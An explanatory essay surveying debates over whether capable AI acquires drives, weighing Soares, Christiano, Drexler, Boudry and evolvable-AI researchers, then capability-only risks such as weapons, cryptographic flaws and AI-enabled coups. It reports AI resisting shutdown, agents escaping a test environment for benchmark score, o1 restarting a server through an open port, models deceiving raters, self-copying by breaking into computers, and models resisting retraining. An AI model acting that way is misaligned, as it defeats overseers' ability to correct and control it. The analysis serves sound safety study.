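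The long-task argument is a warning because of the mismatch between what the AI wants and what people asked for. An AI that strongly wanted exactly what people asked for would be very useful. But Soares writes that if it wants something else, a system built to get past obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle.

In Soares's evolutionary comparison, aliens watch early humans and conclude that they are trying to maximise their descendants, until birth control proves otherwise. One commenter doubted that attentive aliens would make this mistake, since an Egyptian papyrus from about 1850 BCE contains contraceptive recipes. People had probably been trying to prevent pregnancy for as long as they had understood that sex causes it. If that is right, the mismatch between what humans wanted and maximising descendants was visible thousands of years before it had much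 effect on birth rates. The comparison would then also suggest that developers who look closely might catch an AI's stray wants while it is still weak, provided it cannot yet hide them.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, wrote the most important reply in the comments under Soares's post. He grants that a language model asked how to achieve X will propose good methods and adapt them when obstacles come up. But if someone then asks it how to achieve Y, it may well work just as hard on Y. Whether the model wanted X in a sense that matters for AI risk depends on whether it keeps pursuing X after the question changes, not on how skilled it is at the task.

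Christiano therefore says the argument uses "want" in two different senses. If a system wants only what its prompt asks for, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do this, and on the system undermining their tests and safety measures. He calls it "a sleight of hand" to show that a system wants things in the harmless sense and then treat it as dangerous. In other words, the long-task argument establishes only that a capable system will pursue an assigned goal, not that it has the drive on which the warning depends.

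Christiano also thought Soares was protecting the theory from evidence. If long-task ability and wanting go together, then models that get better at long tasks without acquiring wants should count against the theory, and in 2023 models were already getting better at them. Christiano asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do until it was "want-y". He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts once AI had made research ten times faster. He thought foreshadowing was a poor example, because any writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then add the hints.

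Christiano expects some AI systems to have troubling wants. He thinks a system that earns high reward across a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that correlated with reward throughout training. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more competent, but he does not think it has much to do with the length of their tasks.

The two views could therefore make different predictions. If Soares is right, systems should become harder to redirect as their tasks get longer. If Christiano is right, they should become harder to redirect as they get better at earning reward in varied situations, even when every task is short. Developers are lengthening the tasks and broadening the training at the same time, so ordinary progress will not show which prediction is right.

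### Wanting in the model and in the software around it

Christiano's reply is mostly about the model, but people seldom use a model alone. A commenter trying to present Soares's side fairly suggested looking for goals in the language model's inputs and outputs. There may be none, but when a scaffold repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, the combined system may pursue an outcome as persistently as Soares describes. As problems get harder, the people running this system have reason to let it handle more obstacles on its own, so they could end up with a dangerous agent without ever training a network that had goals.

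This is a good reason to test whole agents and not just models. It doesn't defeat Christiano's point, because someone can open the scaffold and change the goal written there. Another commenter compared such an agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager looks after the long run, and imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work. That training would teach the AI to do what looks useful to the rater, and the project might still get finished. The commenter added that corporations seem to work this way. Someone objected that employees do want things, since they want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The commenter agreed, but doubted that any of those wants had to be long-term.

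In 2023, the same commenter said this reassurance would no longer hold if agents came to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning and little from imitating people or from human-made scaffolds. According to Bengio, developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to act, so the comparison with a supervised employee is less reassuring than it was.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who popularised "point of no return", answered Christiano differently. He agreed that wants people can see and change would be very safe, but said they would still be wants. He preferred to establish first that systems good at long tasks want things, and then to argue about whether people could control those wants. Much of his hope for a technical solution rested on AI whose reasoning people could read and trust. Christiano replied that it would then be better just to show people agents achieving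 goals and warn them that more competent agents would be frightening if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly the pitch he already gave.

So the two men disagreed more about Soares's post than about the machines. But Kokotajlo's answer creates a problem for the view he was defending. If control is a separate question, a system can be extremely capable, want things in the behaviourist sense and still be on the safe side of the threshold. There would be a second threshold after all, at the point where people can no longer change what the system wants.

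### Whether intelligence means achieving goals

Some people reach the conclusion by definition. A well-known definition associated with the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* similarly defines an AI as an algorithm with the ability to achieve goals "in varied and general situations", whatever goes on inside it. Under these definitions, a general AI without goals sounds like a contradiction.

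Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defended a strong version of this view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2025). "For me, having a goal is the essence of intelligence," he said, and he cited John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. Patel then brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton allowed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal.

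Sutton's conclusion that language models are not really intelligent doesn't support Soares, because how people define intelligence has no bearing on which machines they can build. If a system could do everything a great scientist does without pursuing anything of its own, it would still do the science even if Sutton refused to call it intelligent. The definitions also refer to an *ability* to achieve goals, and a locksmith may be able to open a door without wanting to. A system that can achieve a wide range of goals must be able to take up whichever one somebody gives it, which describes B better than C.

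A reader's comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that goals can exist without intelligence, since bacteria seek food and avoid hazards but are not intelligent. The engineer Eric Drexler argues against the view that capability brings wanting with it in his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025). Every intelligence people have known arose through biological evolution, he argues, and this shaped their intuitions about intelligence. He thinks AI is different. If he is right, goals may seem part of the definition of intelligence only because animals have them.

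Sutton once proposed a subtler view in a 2016 essay, according to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*. He suggested that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is useful for understanding its behaviour, so having a goal partly depends on the observer. This may explain why people can disagree about whether the same agent wants anything. A user who can redirect it with one sentence has little need for the word "want", but someone trying and failing to stop it probably does need the word.

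### Whether B could exist

While the job lasts, B and C both want the plant in the behaviourist sense. Soares's argument rules out a version of B that gives up easily, but not B as described, which persists until the company cancels. Concluding that capability leads to C rather than B requires the further premise that a system good at getting around obstacles will treat the cancellation as one of them.

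Skill at getting around obstacles does not in itself make an AI resist a change of goal. A taxi driver who knows the whole map will find a way around a closed road, but will not try to get around a passenger who asks to go somewhere else, because the request changes the destination rather than blocking the way to it. A better driver will change course more smoothly. So it seems possible for an AI at any level of ability to accept a new goal.

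The more serious difficulty is in training. Suppose a developer trains a system on thousands of long projects and nobody ever cancels one. A system that does whatever its current instructions require and a system that finishes whatever it starts would get identical scores on every project, so the developer couldn't use the scores to choose between them. Soares's claim about mismatched wants therefore applies here. The two systems would behave differently only when a customer cancelled a project. The developer should include cancellations in the training, but the system might then learn to obey only the kind it had met there.

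The reviewer of Soares's post listed three ways to avoid disaster even if Soares is right about wanting. A system could want to act with integrity as well as to finish its task, and integrity could win when the two conflict, as it does in some people. Developers could shape what the system wants so that it never finds turning on them attractive. Or people could keep a human in the loop and not build AI that completes long projects by itself. The reviewer considered these possible in principle but difficult in practice. MIRI is much more pessimistic about the first two because it thinks developers have no reliable way to give a system any particular goal.

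### What the long tasks of 2026 show

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. That length had been growing exponentially, and they argued that longer tasks demand more initiative. By late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could not do this if they gave up at the first error, so Soares was right that long-task ability and persistence would arrive together. This was a fairly easy prediction, however, because it is hard to see how an agent could get through a day of difficult work without wanting, as he defines it.

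The same agents ordinarily pursue one goal under today's instructions and a different one under tomorrow's, as one would expect from Christiano's account. But assigned goals have not always kept them within bounds. According to Suleyman, the agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 did so only to maximise a benchmark score. An earlier case from the book, retold in AI Frontiers, seems more innocent. OpenAI's o1 model was working on a hacking exercise when it found that the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. It found an open port, started the server itself and completed the exercise. Much the same resourcefulness gets an agent past accidental obstacles and deliberate barriers. Neither case shows that an agent would keep pursuing a goal after people had withdrawn it.

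A day of software work may also be too easy a test, because a program can often check the work along the way, which isn't possible in science that takes years. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that autopilots have flown planes for longer and longer periods without anyone changing their mind about what autopilots want.

Another commenter asked for predictions that could be proved wrong, and offered some. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a novel picked at random from an American bookstore. If that happened, they put the chance that an AI could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4 at 85 per cent. Others replied that the disagreement was all about "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure.

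Task length doesn't measure it either. A more informative test would be to interrupt agents halfway through long jobs, give them a different target, and record how much of their effort still went towards the old one. If that share rose with the length of the job, even among agents with the same training, Soares would have evidence for his view that doesn't just follow from his definition.

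## The view that intelligence does not produce drives

Soares starts from what a long task requires of a system, while other writers start from where wants come from. Every animal that wants food or safety descends from ancestors that lived long enough to breed. These writers think that history produced the wants, and that intelligence evolved alongside them and served them but did not cause them. An AI has no such history, so they think it could become enormously capable and still have no drives, unless somebody built them in or let AI systems evolve for themselves.

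The idea predates today's chatbots. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich cite a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. By their account of the reasoning, people might have good grounds to fear intelligent aliens, which presumably would have evolved and could be as hungry for power as humans are, but not machines that people built themselves. In *What Does AI Want?* (July 2026), Boudry also draws on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers "superintelligence" an incoherent term with a comic-book prefix and thinks the debate needs more cognitive science.

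### What training selects for

Eric Drexler has developed the view furthest. He revised his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new title suits it better, because Drexler accepts that AI systems sometimes pursue goals. He denies that a drive to survive comes with intelligence by default.

His principle is that "what selects determines what survives; what survives determines what exists." In nature, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal's genes have been copied in an unbroken chain for billions of years, and any ancestor that died before reproducing would have broken it. Everything in the animal's mind therefore had to help with survival and reproduction, or come along with something that did.

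Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it makes fewer errors on some task. Researchers then keep the network designs, training methods and data that give useful results. A system does not score better in either process by ensuring its own survival. In evolution, an animal that dies before reproducing passes on nothing, but a half-trained network that performs badly is the starting point for the next adjustment. Evolution also cannot pass a bird's wings to a bat, whereas laboratories copy one another's good ideas from published papers.

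Organisms have to reproduce, repair themselves, stay alive continuously and act on the world, but Drexler finds that AI has to do none of these things. A company can copy a model, update it, or start it up only when there is work, and the model does not have to do anything for this to happen.

He thinks this process produces responsive agency by default, meaning that the system applies its intelligence to a task when someone prompts it or gives it a role. He argues that responsive agency remains possible at every level of ability, even for civilisation-scale projects. Long projects will need memory, and he expects systems to carry skills and a picture of the world from one job to the next. But a system can retain knowledge without having a self that wants to survive. For example, many copies of a system can pool what each has learned without any one copy having to survive.

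This view explains why today's agents can work on a difficult problem all day and then take up an unrelated one when somebody asks, which the argument from long tasks leaves puzzling. An animal that had spent all day stalking prey would be harder to redirect.

Drexler calls goals that arise in other ways "contingent agency", because they depend on particular choices in training or design. A language model can reproduce goal-seeking from human text when the context prompts it. Reinforcement learning and software that maintains a goal can also make a system goal-directed. He thinks developers can correct such patterns more easily than a drive that the whole system was organised around. He adds that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

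Drexler makes a good case that AI will not fear death as animals do, but his case against drives in general is weaker. If selection criteria determine which traits survive, as he argues, then developers who select for finished tasks may end up with systems that are stubborn about finishing. He compares AI development to breeding domestic animals for usefulness, but animals bred to be useful can have strong drives. Breeders selected border collies for herding, and many will herd children or ducks unprompted when there are no sheep. Telling them to stop doesn't remove the urge. Drexler could reply that collies descend from wolves and that breeders only reshaped an existing hunting drive. Whether imitating human text gives a model something comparable to reshape depends on the particular model and can't be settled from the history of selection.

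### Separating planning from choosing and acting

In addition to relying on the default, Drexler proposes a "Structured Agency Architecture", which divides a large project among people and many AI systems so that none of them is an agent pursuing the whole project.

1. *Planning.* AI models draft several alternative plans. The plans are documents, and nobody is yet committed to any of them.
2. *Choosing.* Other models examine the plans from different angles. People pick one or ask for changes.
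3. *Acting.* Further systems carry out specific tasks, with limits on their authority and resources.
4. *Checking.* Assessment systems observe the results and report to everyone involved, so that people can revise the plan.

The limits restrict what each system may do and spend, but not how intelligent it is. Drexler thinks more intelligence improves every one of these roles. He points out that people already organise most large projects this way, with planning teams, decision-makers, operating units and auditors. He earlier called such arrangements "open agencies", in contrast to opaque, unitary agents.

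Suppose the electricity company from the earlier example builds its power plant like this. One group of models drafts three designs and another looks for flaws in them. Managers choose a design. A purchasing system can buy turbines up to a set price and do nothing else. When the drillers hit soft ground, a monitoring system reports it and the planners suggest responses. If the company cancels the project, the managers stop approving steps, and no system has a finished plant as its target. Soares is right that something has to steer a long project as events unfold, but here the project repeatedly needs approval from people, who can stop it by withholding that approval.

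The planners are the obvious weak point. A planning model with a preference of its own could favour it in all three designs, so any design the managers chose would serve that preference. A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* objects that writing plans down is not enough for safety, and that researchers also need to examine what happens inside the models. Drexler's design offers some protection, because the company could get plans and criticism from several unrelated models. He objects to the common assumption that all highly capable AIs would conspire against people, which requires them all to be goal-seeking entities and all to rebel. Even without conspiring, models that learned from much the same text might share a blind spot.

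The drawback is that people have to keep making the decisions. A company in a hurry could hand those decisions to an AI as well, and it would then have built something close to system B.

Drexler admits that the design addresses some kinds of failure, only reduces others, and leaves some untouched. He also leaves out several topics, including how such organisations would function at different scales and handle particular breakdowns, how training on human behaviour affects the models, and why giving people what they seem to want could be catastrophic. He discusses some of them in other essays in the series. He regards the last as the main danger. He thinks the pressure on AI systems is to please people, and that systems that succeed could erode human judgement without wanting anything.

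### Two meanings of "goal"

Boudry reached similar conclusions through evolutionary biology before he came across Drexler's essay. He thinks much of the fear of AI depends on our using the word "goal" for two different things. The goals of evolved creatures are "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives", tied to a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, while those of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry argues that people confuse the two and so expect a machine with a target to be selfish and domineering too.

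Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't intend to fool anyone, but its genes spread if predators fall for the mimicry. Nothing about the future of a language model in use depends on whether people believe it. Boudry therefore argues that models show only the appearance of deception, though he grants that the appearance can be worrying enough.

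The argument is less convincing for models that are still in training. If a model fools its raters and scores well, training makes it more likely to do so again. This feedback loop lets successful deception shape the model, even though no creature's survival depends on it.

Boudry's two kinds of goal also leave out a lot. He describes the goals of machines as programmed, but a language model gets its goals from training. A trained goal could persist across contexts and resist new instructions even if the system had no sense of self and no interest in survival. That goal would be a drive as defined here, but it would fit neither of his descriptions.

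The same confusion was central to a dispute over a policy proposal in the summer of 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Séb Krier, who works at Google, listed nine objections. The seventh was that the plan assumed a "Sand God" picture of AI, in which AI has drives and is inherently misaligned. He said he was questioning whether AI's capability must come "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own", not how capable AI would become. He recommended Drexler's work as an alternative.

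*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* takes Krier to mean that nobody should speak of AIs as having drives, and asks how else people are supposed to talk about what AIs do. It argues that staff at the leading laboratories talk about the motivations of AI systems because it is "useful and predictive" to take the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals. If Krier meant that there could be only one AI with one set of goals, the response says it makes no such prediction, since its scenario contains many AIs with different goals.

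Boudry answered that this missed the point, because "unitary" referred to whether each AI's goals are coherent enough for people to treat it as a single agent. This is clearly the better reading of Krier. The misunderstanding is easier to forgive given a September 2025 post by Krier, quoted on the blog New Savanna. In it, he called treating future AIs as a separate species with their own goals something like a category error, though he thought such AIs were not impossible. He also expected AGI to be a distributed ecosystem of models from different companies and states. The AI Futures Project could agree with him about the number of AIs and still disagree about what each would be like.

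Its point about prediction doesn't settle that disagreement. Boudry and Friederich themselves apply the intentional stance to chess programs, and even to strands of DNA. Krier can accept that saying an agent wants to finish a job helps predict that it will look for a way around an obstacle. The two sides would make different predictions only if somebody withdrew the job. The AI Futures Project had some reason to complain that Krier had not explained how his view of AI goals differed from its own, but it also described its own write-up on the subject as mostly obsolete.

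### Could AI systems evolve drives?

If drives come from selection for survival, AI systems could acquire them by undergoing such selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they will. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and multiply more than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. In his view, AI systems meet them because there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks concluded that competition would favour selfish AI, and compared dangerous systems to an invasive species.

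Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. The conditions can be met whoever or whatever does the selecting, but the resulting traits depend on it. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

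Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because they mostly choose their own mates. AI is thoroughly domesticated by this standard, since people decide which systems to build, keep and release. Engineers built GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow from rival systems, which further weakens the comparison with evolution.

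Boudry and Friederich say that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could breed AI for lethality, just as some people breed dogs to fight. They also consider an AI that understands what its breeders are looking for and pretends to be docile. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain its selfishness. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it offers little reassurance. A mistake in training could supply the first unwanted goal, and breeders who rejected every system that showed such a goal would then favour the ones that hid it. Boudry and Friederich set aside catastrophes of this kind as non-Darwinian. They also leave aside the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself.

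The best-known opposing paper is *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels. They warn of systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems reproduce in open environments and selection arises without anyone choosing it. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

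One of their examples is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. None of the programs was intelligent, yet parasites evolved, and then parasites of the parasites. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives a natural example, the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence. The researchers conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human ability.

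Selection among copies complicates the idea that the threshold is capability plus drive. In the power-plant example, system D was persistent but weak, and revoking its passwords stopped it. Suppose D had been copying itself to other computers with small changes each time. Revoking passwords would remove the copies that depended on them and leave the others to multiply. After enough rounds, the surviving copies would be very good at avoiding removal, although nobody had trained them for it. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, and argue that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it.

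They also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected cattle for milk and crops for size, and neither became harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have bred chess programs for decades, and that programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control. But a chess program knows nothing beyond the board, so the ease of controlling it is poor evidence about systems that know a great deal about people and computers.

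The two sides also disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and keeps the new version if it does well. The agents become better at programming, and so at rewriting agents. Boudry replies that people wrote the coding tests that decide which agents survive, so this is still breeding. When Müller and colleagues object that anyone can copy and modify a published model, he answers that a thousand breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that medieval crops and dogs came about in the same way. This seems right as long as someone is choosing which models to keep. A fraudster who keeps whichever model best evades spam filters is a breeder too, although the resulting traits may be close to those that Müller and colleagues fear.

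*Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) argues that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. It adds that current systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into computers to do so. It accepts that this copying is not evolution, but argues that it makes the move to an ecosystem possible. Evolution also requires heritable variation, which this copying lacks. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses make exact copies of themselves, and so spread without evolving. Another letter to the journal, Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), argues that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

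The two sides hold similar views on policy. Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he thinks some AI will probably "go feral" anyway, by accident or because somebody wants it to. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails because breeders shaped their ancestors. A feral AI might likewise stay fairly docile for some time, but its docility would last only if it did not reduce the number of copies the system left behind.

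### Is one safe design enough?

Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mostly on his opponents, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only one design that stays capable and under control.

This is a fair point against Soares, who called it nearly a contradiction for an AI to succeed at long tasks without wanting things. One working counterexample would refute a claim that strong, but it would have to be a real one. People in human organisations can divide planning from action on large projects, but they have goals of their own, so the comparison doesn't show that AI models without such goals could do the same.

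A forecast of disaster has to assume only that some highly capable AI will sooner or later have a drive towards something people do not want, not that every such AI will. The existence of a safe system does not rule this out. If twenty developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of building only safe systems, the chance that all twenty would succeed would be only about 36 per cent.

Whether one failure among twenty would be fatal depends on what the other nineteen could do about it. In his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler expected powerful self-modifying agents to appear after superintelligent abilities already existed in other forms. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, he assumed that someone would eventually build a dangerous agent and thought safe AI services could help protect people from it. Boudry similarly wants docile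 AIs to hunt down feral ones.

This could work if the safe systems came first, were at least roughly as capable as the dangerous one, and could respond fast enough. Drexler's design gets much of its safety from pausing for people to decide, and an attacker would not have to pause. Defenders could approve some responses in advance, as antivirus software isolates a suspicious file before asking anyone. But the more they approve in advance, the more power they give to systems that nobody is checking at the time.

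A proven safe design would also make it easier to forgo the dangerous kind. If persistent, self-directed agents were the only route to new medicines and cheap energy, a country that banned them would have to give those up. But if Drexler is right, it could ban the agents and still have both.

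## The view that capability alone can end human control

If Drexler is right, a country could have highly capable AI that wants nothing, but its people would still want things. Some researchers think that combination is enough for a permanent loss of control. The argument that drive is the threshold assumes that people can correct the mistakes of a capable AI without drive, but in the dangers described here the AI does what somebody asked and may make no mistake.

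In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists two dangers of capability separately from the danger of AI with bad goals. Small groups could use AI to get biological and cyber weapons, and large groups could use it to impose totalitarian rule on the world. A third danger does not require anyone to misuse AI, because people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence.

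All three could be terrible without being a point of no return. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity can never recover its full potential. By these definitions, the Black Death was catastrophic but not existential, though it killed a third of Europe.

### Weapons for anyone who asks

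A rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire chemists to make a weapon. *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, points out that the hard part is finding the team and persuading them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. Suppose a plot needs five specialists, and each has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing and keeping quiet. Only one plot in 100,000 would recruit all five at the first attempt. System A, the question-answerer from the power-plant example, could supply the expertise of all five without having to be persuaded. Aguirre describes this as giving many more people "high capability plus high loyalty".

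Hacking already shows this trend. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

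Even a very deadly attack would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Grey and Segerie accept that civilisation could collapse and never recover, but they consider it extremely unlikely.

 

The recipe and the model would still exist after an attack, so recovery would also require preventing the next one. Aguirre thinks improved safeguards may be enough for models that a responsible company controls. But if anyone can download a model, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The irreversible step may therefore be releasing the model, long before anyone uses it to do harm.

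### Flaws in the internet's codes

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, provides a current example of danger from knowledge alone. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also reports a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

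In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the codes that keep online data secure. The models did not create these flaws, which come from the mathematics behind the codes and are as old as the codes themselves. Anyone who learned how to exploit them could do so regardless of what the models wanted, if anything, and even if both companies deleted the models.

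Recovery looks possible in this case. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rely on different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years early. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) treated the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

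The replacement was ready partly by luck, since cryptographers had developed it out of fear of quantum computers. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, unless it undermined all the hard problems that codes depend on. In that case people would have no new standard to adopt, and strangers might have to exchange secret keys in person before communicating privately. That would be very expensive, but banks and governments managed without public-key cryptography until the 1970s.

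Secrecy will probably not last, because if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could too. New standards also can't protect messages already recorded under a broken code. But a comparable discovery about viruses would be much harder to recover from, because nobody can replace the human immune system the way engineers can replace a code.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

A would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this dependence restrains governments: soldiers and police may refuse an order, and they may turn against a government that badly mistreats the population they come from. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services.

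AI could remove that restraint. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call the result an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Amodei, quoted in Gizmodo, compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If this population took orders from one person, it could plan the coup, watch for opposition and run the ministries afterwards. With enough armed robots, it could also do the army's work. System B could do all of this. Its lack of drive would even appeal to a coup leader, because B would not build its own power base as officials do.

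Even a brutal dictatorship of this kind could end, because dictators quarrel with their allies, lose wars and die. Recovery would require someone with the means to resist, such as a foreign state, an army that had kept its human soldiers, or a rival group with its own AI. Perfect obedience also makes the dictator vulnerable, because if B obeys whoever holds the password, anyone who steals the password can control B.

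### Whether the AI would refuse

The strongest objection to treating obedience as safety is that removing an AI's drive would make a coup easier. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd because he cares about something besides his orders, but an AI that cares only about its instructions seems to have no such reason to refuse.

The reply is that developers can train an AI to refuse without giving it aims of its own. Under the constitution Anthropic uses in training, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Such a refusal meets only half the definition of a drive. The refusal withstands new instructions, but the system does not seek out coups to prevent and can sit idle between requests.

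A model's refusal to help with a coup is a safeguard as long as the plotters cannot retrain the model. The people best placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup, such as a head of government or the executives of an AI company, might be able to train the refusal out or order a model that never had it. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A model could resist retraining to protect its refusal, but resisting correction by its owners is exactly what makes drive dangerous.

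Leaving the protection with people would be safer. A legislature could require several independent bodies to approve changes to military AI, and let outside inspectors check for hidden instructions. The plotters would then have to win over other people, as they did when they needed soldiers.

To refuse to help with a coup, a model must also recognise that one is under way. Plotters could divide the work into requests for harmless-looking things, such as a duty roster, a map of radio masts and a draft emergency law. Governments sometimes have good reasons to ask for all of these, so a model that refused too readily could obstruct a lawful government in a real emergency. If the model deferred to official papers instead, it would help anyone who could forge them.

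### Losing influence without an enemy

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about a loss of control that nobody plans. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because of voting and consumer choice, but also because these institutions depend on human work. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

The economy is one example. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. As AI gets better at that work, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that a machine may soon have. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so falling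 wages would be a late warning.

States would change for similar reasons. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way, and if AI also did its policing, it would have less to fear from protests. In culture, even the most destructive ideologies have needed living people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do. AI could keep spreading an ideology even after that ideology had ruined its believers.

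The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and give people an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem into politics, because the state gains leverage over citizens who live on its payments and no longer have economic leverage of their own.

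The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. He thinks they include the feedback that makes each problem worse but not the feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the course of events might branch or reverse. He adds that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

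Jedlička is surely right that people would not give up their jobs and influence quietly. But resistance works best when it disrupts something that others depend on. Dockers can close a port today by striking, but they would lose that power if nobody needed their work. His objection is therefore strongest in the early years, when ordinary politics could still reverse the trend. Governments mostly lack the measurements they would need to tell when those years were ending. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

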